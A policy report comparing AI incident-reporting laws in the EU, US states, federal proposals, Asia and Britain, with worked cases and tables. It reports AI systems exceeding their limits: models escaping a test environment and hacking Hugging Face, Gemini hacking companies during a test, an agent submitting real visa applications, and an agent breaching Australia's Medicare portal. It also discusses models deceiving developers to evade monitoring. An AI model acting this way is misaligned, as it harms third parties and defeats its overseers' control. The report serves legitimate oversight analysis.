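The Act gives no precise meaning to many of the words in its definition of a serious incident, and DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the resulting confusion. Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announcement, the Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template on 26 September and took comments until 7 November.

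The Commission does not appear to have finalised its draft guidance on incident reporting. Latham & Watkins had expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, and Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations, listed incident reporting among the subjects of guidance the Commission would develop during 2026. Latvia's central bank still describes the guidance as a draft in its list of AI Act documents, which already includes the postponed dates from the Omnibus. The thresholds below could therefore change.

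The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns. To do that, it has to include harms in which AI played only a part, and the draft defines causes broadly. A malfunction counts as a cause if, without it, the harm would not have occurred in the form it did, or probably would not have. The editors of the AI Incident Database use a very similar test.

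Freshfields explains that an AI output can trigger a report even if it causes harm only indirectly, through a human decision or another process, as long as the deployer used the system as intended or in a foreseeable way. The draft's examples include a wrong analysis of a medical image that leads to the wrong treatment, and a recruitment tool that discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. By the same logic, a city can't avoid a report just because a caseworker signed the refusal letter that a faulty score prompted.

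The thresholds for harm are much stricter. For critical infrastructure, Taylor Wessing (2025) describes a disruption as serious when it creates an imminent threat to life or physical safety. Freshfields' summary also includes the destruction of key infrastructure and disruption of social and economic activities. In either case, the disruption must also be irreversible. Examples could include a structure that has to be rebuilt, the permanent loss of essential records, contaminated water or soil, or a rail junction or substation that is permanently out of action.

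If a pumping station stopped for six hours and then restarted, the stoppage would not meet this test, even if it left a whole town without water. It could be reportable under the heading for health if someone became seriously ill as a result, but not otherwise. The authorities would learn about the rare case in which an AI system ruins a pump, but not about the repeated stoppages beforehand that might have warned them.

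The draft also sets a minimum for property damage. Damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the item for its intended purpose, and it should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. For a €40,000 forklift, the minimum is €2,000, so a scrape that costs €1,500 to repair falls below it. This seems sensible, since warehouse vehicles often scrape things.

Under the draft, an infringement of fundamental rights must be reported only if it significantly interferes with rights under the EU's Charter on a large scale. Article 3(49) does not contain this condition, which Taylor Wessing explains is meant to prevent too many reports. One family losing a benefit because of a biased score would not meet it, but a score that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods would.

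Only the city or its supplier can compare thousands of refusals. To find out whether the score treats ethnic groups differently, they may need data on ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. The Omnibus now allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect bias, but the same article states that it does not oblige them to look for bias. A city that doesn't check will probably never identify a reportable incident.

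### Sectors that already have reporting laws

Article 73(9) limits AI Act reporting to infringements of fundamental rights for providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. Those laws include three from 2022. NIS2 covers the cybersecurity of important organisations, the CER Directive covers the resilience of critical ones such as power and water suppliers, and DORA covers the digital systems of financial firms. Article 73(10) makes a similar exception for medical devices.

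Suppose an AI system at a waterworks adds too much chlorine and forty people fall ill. If the CER duty counts as equivalent, the illness is reported to the authority that handles CER reports, not to the one that collects AI incidents. Article 73(9) does not require the CER report to mention that an AI system set the dose. The draft template for AI Act reports has a field for parallel reports under other laws, but nobody would fill in that template in this case.

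Taylor Wessing welcomes the exception because it prevents duplicate reports, which a waterworks should not have to write during an emergency. But the exception also means that future AI Act statistics will, by design, leave out physical harm in several sectors, so a low number of reports from utilities would be no more informative than the repositories' low numbers are today.

The scope of the exception is not yet clear. Taylor Wessing and Freshfields list NIS2 among the equivalent laws, but the European Commission asked respondents in its questionnaire whether the duties in CER, DORA, NIS2, the General Data Protection Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act are "always", "sometimes" or "never" equivalent. The draft gave worked examples for CER and DORA, and the Commission planned to explain the overlap with the other laws later.

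It is also unclear whether the exception requires the AI system's provider to be subject to the other law. The wording reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu does require this. A water company that buys its dosing software is only the deployer, and the software firm that provides it may not be subject to CER. Read literally, Article 73(9) would then leave the software firm with its full duty to report. The Commission's questionnaire, however, describes the exception as applying to *systems* that are subject to the other laws, which would exempt the software firm. The difference is important when one firm supplies hundreds of small utilities, because that firm may be the only organisation that could see the same fault in all of them.

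### When the duty begins

Formally, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date Article 113 sets for every provision it doesn't list separately. The Omnibus changed Article 113 to postpone Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, apart from one paragraph about guidelines, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not change.

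However, Article 73 binds only the providers of high-risk AI systems. Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk, and it is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which the Omnibus postponed. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) defines high-risk AI simply as a system that falls under Article 6. Until that article applies, the duty to report exists but binds no providers. The deployer's duty to tell the provider is in Section 3 of the same chapter, so the Omnibus postponed it outright.

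Article 111(2) has almost the same effect. It exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant part of Chapter III began to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every system in use today is older than that date, so the exemption would apply even if a court treated Article 6 as only a definition that people could use early. The Omnibus does not state the consequence for Article 73, but the two arguments together leave little doubt that Article 73 has no practical effect on Annex III systems before 2 December 2027, or on Annex I systems before 2 August 2028.

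The legislators introduced the delay because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities in time. Otherwise, companies would have had to comply without knowing how, and some countries might have had no authority ready to receive a report.

The exemption for older systems could matter for longer than the delay. The European Union's explanatory recital applies it to a "type and model" rather than to each unit sold. A vendor that lawfully supplies one unit of a task-assignment system to a warehouse in November 2027 can still sell the same design to other warehouses in 2029 without any duty to report incidents, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. It is unclear whether retraining the model on new data would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but systems for private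 warehouses and factories have none.

### Optimisation systems and the safety component

The Omnibus also narrowed the group of systems that the reporting duty will cover when it takes effect. Under the Act, much of the software in machines and infrastructure is high-risk only if it counts as a safety component. The new definition covers a component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them.

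A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that people use solely for the non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. The concern stated in the Omnibus is that the old definition was unclear and could make systems high-risk without good reason. This is understandable, because software that dims the lights in an empty aisle should not need the same paperwork as an emergency brake.

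Article 6(1b) limits the exclusion. A system still qualifies as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, even if its provider sells it as an efficiency tool. The Omnibus therefore does not exclude all optimisation software, though a quick reading of the recital might suggest that it does. But the provider is the first to decide whether a system qualifies, and usually has to do so before any accident. The provider also determines the system's intended purpose and has an obvious interest in describing it as efficiency.

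The parcel depot's scheduler, which kept postponing conveyor maintenance, would probably fall outside the reporting duty. It plans work for a whole depot and is not a component of a regulated machine. The depot is also unlikely to be critical infrastructure of a kind listed in Annex III, and postponing maintenance is not a decision about an individual worker.

### Machinery and double regulation

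Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two sections. For products in Section A, such as lifts, the Act applies alongside the product law. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the product law is supposed to cover the rest. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, including any AI braking system that is part of a forklift. Articles 72 and 73 will therefore never apply directly to such a system.

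Equivalent duties are supposed to return through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements to that law by delegated act, which means it writes the rules itself and Parliament or the Council can object. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

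Legislators made the change to avoid double regulation. Under the original arrangement, a forklift maker would have had to satisfy two laws about the same brake, each with its own requirements and standards. In the recital, the legislators cite possible overlaps between the two laws and the specific nature of the machinery sector, and they promise a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

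Trade unions are not convinced that workers will be as safe. Ståhl and Romani warn that simpler rules must not weaken workers' safety, citing the forklift near miss as an example of the danger.

Their example does not show that the move to Section B reduced incident reporting. Nobody was hurt, so Article 73 would not have required a report under the old arrangement either. The forklift's lack of a useful record supports their case better. The AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems include automatic logging, but whether a forklift must keep a useful log now depends on what the Commission writes into the Machinery Regulation. The move does not in itself cause a delay, since 2 August 2028 is also the date for the products that stayed in Section A. But if the Commission is late, those products will have a reporting duty on that date and forklifts will not.

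The list of articles that the delegated acts must reflect includes Article 73, under which the provider reports to the authority, but not Article 26, under which the deployer tells the provider. A forklift maker could therefore have a duty to report serious injuries while the warehouse has no duty to tell the maker about them. The warehouse may have to report the injuries under workplace safety law, but that report goes to a different authority and need not mention the AI system. The Commission might close this gap, but that may be hard because the Omnibus requires it to add health and safety requirements to an annex that mainly governs how manufacturers design and build machines.

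The legislators could have reduced duplication without changing the rules on incident reports, as their approach to lifts and other products in Section A shows. For those products, the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act where product law already gives equal protection. Articles 26, 72 and 73 are not on that list, so they will continue to apply in full.

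### Four systems under the Act

The table shows how these rules would apply to four systems of the kind that warehouses, cities and utilities use, if the final version keeps the thresholds in the Commission's draft.

| System | Category | Who reports | What triggers a report | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI braking on a forklift | Machinery safety component (Annex I, Section B), if the machine needs third-party assessment | Probably the vehicle's maker, under rules still to come | Probably death, serious injury or serious property damage | By 2 August 2028, if the delegated acts are ready |
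| A city's benefit risk score | Access to essential public services (Annex III) | The provider, after the city informs it | Mainly a large-scale infringement of fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 for new systems, 2 August 2030 for older ones |
| Warehouse software that assigns tasks by individual behaviour | Management of workers (Annex III) | The provider, after the warehouse informs it | Serious injury or death, or large-scale discrimination | 2 December 2027 for new designs, none for older ones unless they change significantly |
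| Energy optimiser for water pumps | Usually not high-risk; critical infrastructure (Annex III) if its failure would endanger health and safety | Usually nobody; otherwise the provider | If high-risk, the four outcomes, or only fundamental rights where an equivalent law applies | Usually none; otherwise 2 December 2027 for new designs |

The row for the benefit score assumes that the city bought it from a supplier. If the city had the score developed and put it into service under its own name, it is the provider as well as the deployer. It would then have to decide whether its own score had infringed people's rights on a large scale, and report itself if so. Some scores are also harder to classify. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes the category as certain uses of AI to give access to essential services. A score that decides who receives a benefit clearly belongs there,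 but the supplier of a score that only selects claims for a human to check might argue that it does not.

The task-assignment software is the clearest case of the four. Annex III expressly includes systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour, and no exception for machinery or utilities applies. The warehouse would still have to connect an injury with a pattern of assignments that built up over weeks. If the software assigned tasks only by distance, without using data about individual workers, it would probably fall outside the category, although it could still send someone up a ladder too many times in one shift.

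The water pumps are the hardest to classify. In a hypothetical case, an optimiser whose only target is to use less electricity learns to run the pumps as little as possible at night. Pressure in the pipes falls, dirty groundwater seeps in through old joints, and several people become seriously ill. The provider had classified the product as performance optimisation because, if the software crashed, the pumps would return to their fixed timetable and nobody would be in danger. That assessment was correct for a breakdown, but people fell ill while the optimiser was working and meeting its target. It is uncertain whether an authority would call this a "failure or malfunctioning" under Article 6(1b). If it would not, the optimiser was never a high-risk system, and its provider has no incident to report under Article 73.

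## What reporting laws outside the EU require

Outside the EU, an optimiser that contaminated a town's water would be even less likely to lead to an AI incident report. The American state laws cover only companies that train the largest general-purpose models, and almost all the events they list involve deaths, injuries or damage on a huge scale. At the federal level, there are bills, a demand from the White House and a set of voluntary practices. It helps to compare these rules by who must report, which systems they cover, what triggers a report and who can read it.

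### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) places the reporting duty on "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count of operations includes any later fine-tuning, and the threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

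A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training has set), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

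A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specific things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

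Only the rule on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. It is also the closest the law comes to requiring reports of alignment failures, since a model that hides its behaviour from its developer is competently pursuing something the developer did not intend. But the rule covers only deception of the developer, so it would not apply if an AI agent misled a warehouse manager about whether it had completed a safety check.

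The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The standard report consists of the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and a statement of whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The law does not require a cause, a software version or logs. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office may choose whether to review those reports.

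The public can't see the reports, because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. It reasoned that they might contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. The office may share them with other parts of government. From January 2027 it must also give the Legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. If only three companies have filed reports, concealing which company did what may mean leaving out most of the details an engineer would want.

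Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. It differs from California's law mainly in procedure.

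| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
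| Annual summaries begin | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

In both states, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report, but neither law sets a civil penalty if they fail to report.

New York's office will have more room to adapt, because it can make rules that require further information, including what happened after an incident. It must also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the law also takes effect at the beginning of 2027, with a 72-hour deadline and essentially the same definition of an incident.

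### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

These definitions had an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, reached the open internet and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident, published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation.

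California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. This is unsurprising given the wording of SB 53, because although the models had escaped OpenAI's control, nobody was hurt and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. The rule on deception is harder to apply. OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But a model can break out through a software flaw without deceiving anybody, and the rule would also require the developer to decide that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

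OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch considers the incident reportable under the AI Act but warns that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure, since the break-in did not clearly cause any of the four outcomes in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they aren't binding. The doubt seems justified, because the Act's definition does not mention unauthorised access as such.

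After the notification, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Under SB 53, California had no mandatory report to follow up. But GovAI points out that the European reporting duty doesn't require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry.

According to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition that the three American states share. They also describe a case in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. California could therefore have received no mandatory reports in a year with several serious break-ins. A lack of reports would be very weak evidence about how often frontier models escape control, and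 no evidence about the software used in ports and benefit offices.

### Federal bills

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that other laws can still apply, such as those on data breaches or on cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors. If none does, a company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to report it.

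Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. The Department of Commerce would consult developers and other experts in deciding which models the bill covers (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Developers of those models would have to report an incident within seven days of discovering it, and Commerce would have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs.

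Moran's bill differs from the state laws mainly in what triggers a report. According to PYMNTS, the triggers include a model's attempts to evade human oversight, even if nobody is harmed. A Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), also lists attempts to gain unauthorised access or resist shutdown, and potentially dangerous capabilities involving cybersecurity or critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified if Commerce had designated the models involved. Penalties would reach $2 million per violation, with each further day counted as a separate offence, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. The reports would be confidential, as they are in California.

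A second House bill, Representative Jay Obernolte's Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, dates from July. It would require reports within 72 hours, whereas an earlier proposal allowed 15 days. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill has four triggers for a critical safety incident, three of which require no harm. The bill would also create a public federal registry of large frontier developers. A third proposal would require covered companies to be able to shut their models down and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. The companies would also have to preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. Investigators could then examine the model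 that failed rather than a later version.

None of these bills is law. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists Moran's bill as referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. One of them includes incident-reporting and outside-audit requirements for developers of advanced AI. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

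### The White House and the voluntary practices

The executive branch moved faster, after Anthropic disclosed in October that a model in testing had submitted visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August, none of which the department processed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling AI companies to report such incidents immediately and fix any damage without delay. Days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for doing so.

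It isn't clear that this demand is legally binding. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report such breakouts. The laboratories have other reasons to cooperate with the White House, but they can decide for themselves what counts as an incident and how soon "immediately" is.

The day after the task force's first formal meeting, the federal agencies NIST (the national standards institute), NSA (the National Security Agency) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, which the administration calls "super intelligence" agents. The practices include limiting an agent's access, preserving evidence, notifying government and sharing information publicly.

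The agencies define a control incident as a significant, "uninstructed" action by an agent that breaches its operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures can be implicit, but they must define the intended task or ensure human oversight. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies do not treat the resulting actions as the primary cause of a control incident. They define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

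By this definition, the Hugging Face break-in was a control incident. The definition could also cover some industrial cases, since the agencies list unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators as an example and note that the practices may apply to deployers of such agents. The reference to *implicit* policies is particularly useful. At the parcel depot whose scheduler kept postponing conveyor maintenance, the managers may never have written down that maintenance mattered more than a few hundred parcels, but they surely assumed it. If the scheduler were a capable AI agent, its repeated postponements might count as a control incident.

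A conventional optimiser would not qualify, because the agencies define an agent as typically involving a generative model with tools. It is also debatable whether postponing maintenance is "uninstructed" when the software has been told to maximise output. Even a clear case would lead only to a voluntary report. The agencies have left severity scores for incidents to future work.

Other federal planning has started from infrastructure rather than laboratories. The government's AI Action Plan, quoted in the NIST presentation *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, May 2026), calls for AI to become part of existing incident response so that failures do as little damage as possible to critical services. This is closer to what a port or water company would need, but it is a plan for responding to failures and does not require operators to report them.

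### Asia, Australia and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply above a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold California uses. Companies above it must identify and reduce risks, set up a system to monitor and respond to AI safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry may therefore learn how a company manages incidents, but the Act sets no deadline for reporting each one.

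The Korean Act also has a broader category, "high-impact" AI, which includes uses in energy, drinking water and decisions about eligibility for public services. This category covers much of the AI that the American state laws leave out. Companies must manage the risks of these systems, provide human oversight and keep documents about their safety measures. These documents could be valuable after an accident, but the Act doesn't require companies to report the accident.

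China requires some AI-specific reports, mainly about content. Under Article 14 of its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they exclude a generative AI planning tool that a factory uses internally.

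Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, has no penalties and does not require companies to report incidents. Article 16 directs the government to analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and to give guidance based on what it finds. If the government heard about a faulty benefit model, it could analyse the case under this article. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and no general duty to report AI incidents. It leaves AI to its existing regulators, an approach the government set out in a 2023 white paper.

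Since 2022, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required organisations to report attacks on AI systems, along with many other kinds of cyber incident, within six hours. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, the September 2025 study of Indian telecoms regulation, found that the country's digital laws cover cybersecurity and data breaches but not failures such as biased decisions or declining performance. For example, a mobile operator would have to report hackers sabotaging a model that manages its phone masts, but the rules on attacks would not apply if the model left a district without a usable signal because it had learned to save electricity.

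The study proposes closing this gap through telecoms regulation, without waiting for a general AI law. Its eight recommendations include requiring reports of high-risk AI failures, having an existing government body manage the data, and standardizing the reporting format. This seems practical, because telecoms companies already have a regulator and reporting channels. But a sector-by-sector approach would not cover warehouses until they had similar rules. The Indian government's AI guidelines of November 2025 recommend a national database of AI incidents but don't oblige anyone to contribute to it.

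Australia has a more immediate reason to act, because an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The government had decided in its National AI Plan of December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws. By November 2026 it was planning tougher AI rules in response to the breach, according to the Australian publication Information Age, but these remain proposals.

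Mengesha and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that only the EU, California and New York mandated AI-specific incident reporting. This is broadly right for general laws about AI safety failures, although New York's duty had not yet taken effect and most of the EU's still hasn't. Illinois will soon have a reporting duty too. China already has an AI-specific duty to report illegal content, so the claim holds only if content violations do not count as incidents. The claim also needs an exception for rules on automated vehicles, which are part of road safety law.

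### A port crane and a benefits office

Two invented cases show how much these laws leave out. In the first, a container port sets its scheduling software to unload ships as quickly as possible. The software keeps postponing one crane's cable inspection because the crane is always needed, and after eight months the cable snaps and kills a dockworker. In the second, a city's eligibility model treats irregular pay as a sign of hidden income and wrongly refuses housing support to 2,000 people over a year.

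California and New York would receive no report of either, because the port, the city and the supplier of an ordinary scheduling program have not trained frontier models. New York also limits its definition of a "person" to individuals and nongovernmental organisations, so a city could not be a frontier developer there even if it trained an enormous model.

The answer might change if the port's scheduler were an agent built on a frontier model. A death caused by "loss of control" of such a model is a critical safety incident, but neither state defines loss of control, and the scheduler followed its instructions exactly. Even if the death counted, the duty to report it would fall on the model's developer and begin only when the developer learned of the incident. The port has no duty to tell the developer. The wrongly refused claims would not count, because they involve no death, bodily injury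 or catastrophic event.

Moran's bill would probably also leave out both cases. Commerce would designate models by their capabilities, and a scheduling program is unlikely to qualify. If the port used a designated model, the model's developer might have to report attempts to bypass a safety control, but postponing an inspection is a much less obvious example than hacking a server. The voluntary federal practices would be more useful to a port that used an advanced agent, especially their advice to keep evidence and reconstruct what the agent did.

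South Korea's law would come closest to covering the city's model, because it classifies eligibility decisions for public services as high-impact. There should at least be documents about how the model worked and who supervised it. The Chinese measures would not apply to either system because neither offers generated content to the public. The Japanese government would have to find out about the refusals on its own. In most of these countries, the port would report the docker's death as an ordinary workplace accident. The 2,000 refusals might lead to only 2,000 separate appeals, or far fewer if most people give up.

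### Why legislators started with frontier developers

It makes sense to begin with a small group of companies. The state laws address the most severe harms, and very few organisations can train models capable of causing them. These companies have engineers, lawyers and detailed logs, and a small government office could read all their reports carefully. A duty on every operator of AI software would reach thousands of warehouses and town halls, many of which don't know exactly what AI they have. The California Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation might then be needed.

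Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this approach is already out of date because thresholds based on computing power cannot account for AI agents, whose risk depends on how autonomously they act, where people deploy them and which tools they can use. A small model that controls a payment system may be more dangerous than a huge one that summarises emails. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

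Open models make the problem worse, because anyone can download and run them on their own machines, where the original developer can't see what happens. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, run locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. That situation involves no one like the frontier developers SB 53 relies on for incident reports. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain through which people deploy AI.

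The reply is convincing for open models, since a company can't report what it can't observe. It is less convincing for agents built on a frontier developer's own service, where the developer may have good logs and remains subject to the law. But the main problem in such cases is the high threshold for harm, which a lower computing threshold would not change. A port's crane scheduler may be neither an agent nor an open model. Of the criteria that Matias and Zhang propose, only deployment context could bring it within a reporting law. Using that criterion would also require many more organizations to report, which would revive the legislators' concern about the burden.

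Starting with frontier AI is a reasonable way to look for rare catastrophes, but it gives governments almost no information about common, smaller failures, even as frontier reports accumulate.

### Which rules are in force

The table shows the position in early December 2026. It leaves out accident, injury and cybersecurity laws that are not specific to AI.

| Jurisdiction and instrument | Who reports | What triggers a report | Who receives it |
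|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | | | |
| EU, AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Serious incidents | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services |
| China, generative AI measures | Providers of generative AI to the public | Illegal content or use | Competent authorities |
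| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies above the computing threshold | No individual incident; they submit the results of risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Nobody | None; the government analyses cases itself | Not applicable |
| **Future start date** | | | |
| New York, RAISE Act (1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Same as California | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
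| Illinois, SB 315 (beginning of 2027) | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as California | State authorities |
| EU, AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities, then the Commission |
| **Proposals** | | | |
| US, AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of designated models | Dangerous behaviour or capabilities, and security breaches | Department of Commerce, then Congress for the worst cases |
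| US, FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Four triggers, three of which need no harm | Federal government |
| US, kill switch bill | Covered companies | Certain incidents | Department of Homeland Security |
| Australia, planned national rules | Still in preparation | Still in preparation | Still in preparation |
| India, recommendations for telecoms | Telecoms sector | High-risk AI failures | An existing government body |
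| **No general AI-specific duty in law** | | | |
| US, White House demand and federal practices | AI developers, without a clear legal duty | Incidents involving their models; the practices also include near misses | Federal officials |
| United Kingdom | Nobody | None | Not applicable |

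## What accident registers record about AI in vehicles, workplaces and utilities

A British port would have to report a dockworker's death under a crane whether or not software played a part. Many failures of AI in vehicles, factories and utilities fall under older reporting duties like this one, most of which don't mention AI. The reports go into accident registers, which are official records of accidents, injuries or outages in one sector. The table lists five registers from the US and one from Britain.

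| Register | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Field for automation or software | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order, US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | 106 named companies | A crash with automation on shortly before impact, above a severity threshold | 5 days; for minor crashes, the 15th of the next month | Yes | Searchable data files, partly redacted |
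| Severe injury reports, US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Employers | Death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours otherwise | No | Searchable for states under federal OSHA |
| Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations (RIDDOR), Britain | Employers, the self-employed and people in control of premises | Death, listed serious injuries, more than seven days off normal work, listed dangerous occurrences | 10 days in most cases, 15 for seven-day injuries | No | Statistics only |
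| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), US | Operators of critical infrastructure, once the final rule takes effect | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | Final form not settled | No |
| Form DOE-417, US Department of Energy | Electric utilities and grid operators | Large power cuts and other grid emergencies | 1 or 6 hours for the most urgent | Boxes for causes, but none for AI | Searchable summaries |
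| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), run by NASA | Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, voluntarily | Anything they consider unsafe | None, but 10 days to gain protection from penalties | Analysts can code equipment and human-machine problems | Searchable, without names |

### Road vehicles

Among these registers, the best evidence on AI harm comes from road crashes. Mengesha and colleagues place vehicle crash filings in the strongest of their four tiers of evidence, where an analyst can read a figure directly from an authoritative source. The US filings that identify automation exist because NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, first ordered them in 2021.

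NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers two kinds of system. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road the whole time. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving, at least in some conditions. The order requires a report if either kind was on at any time from 30 seconds before a crash until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts.

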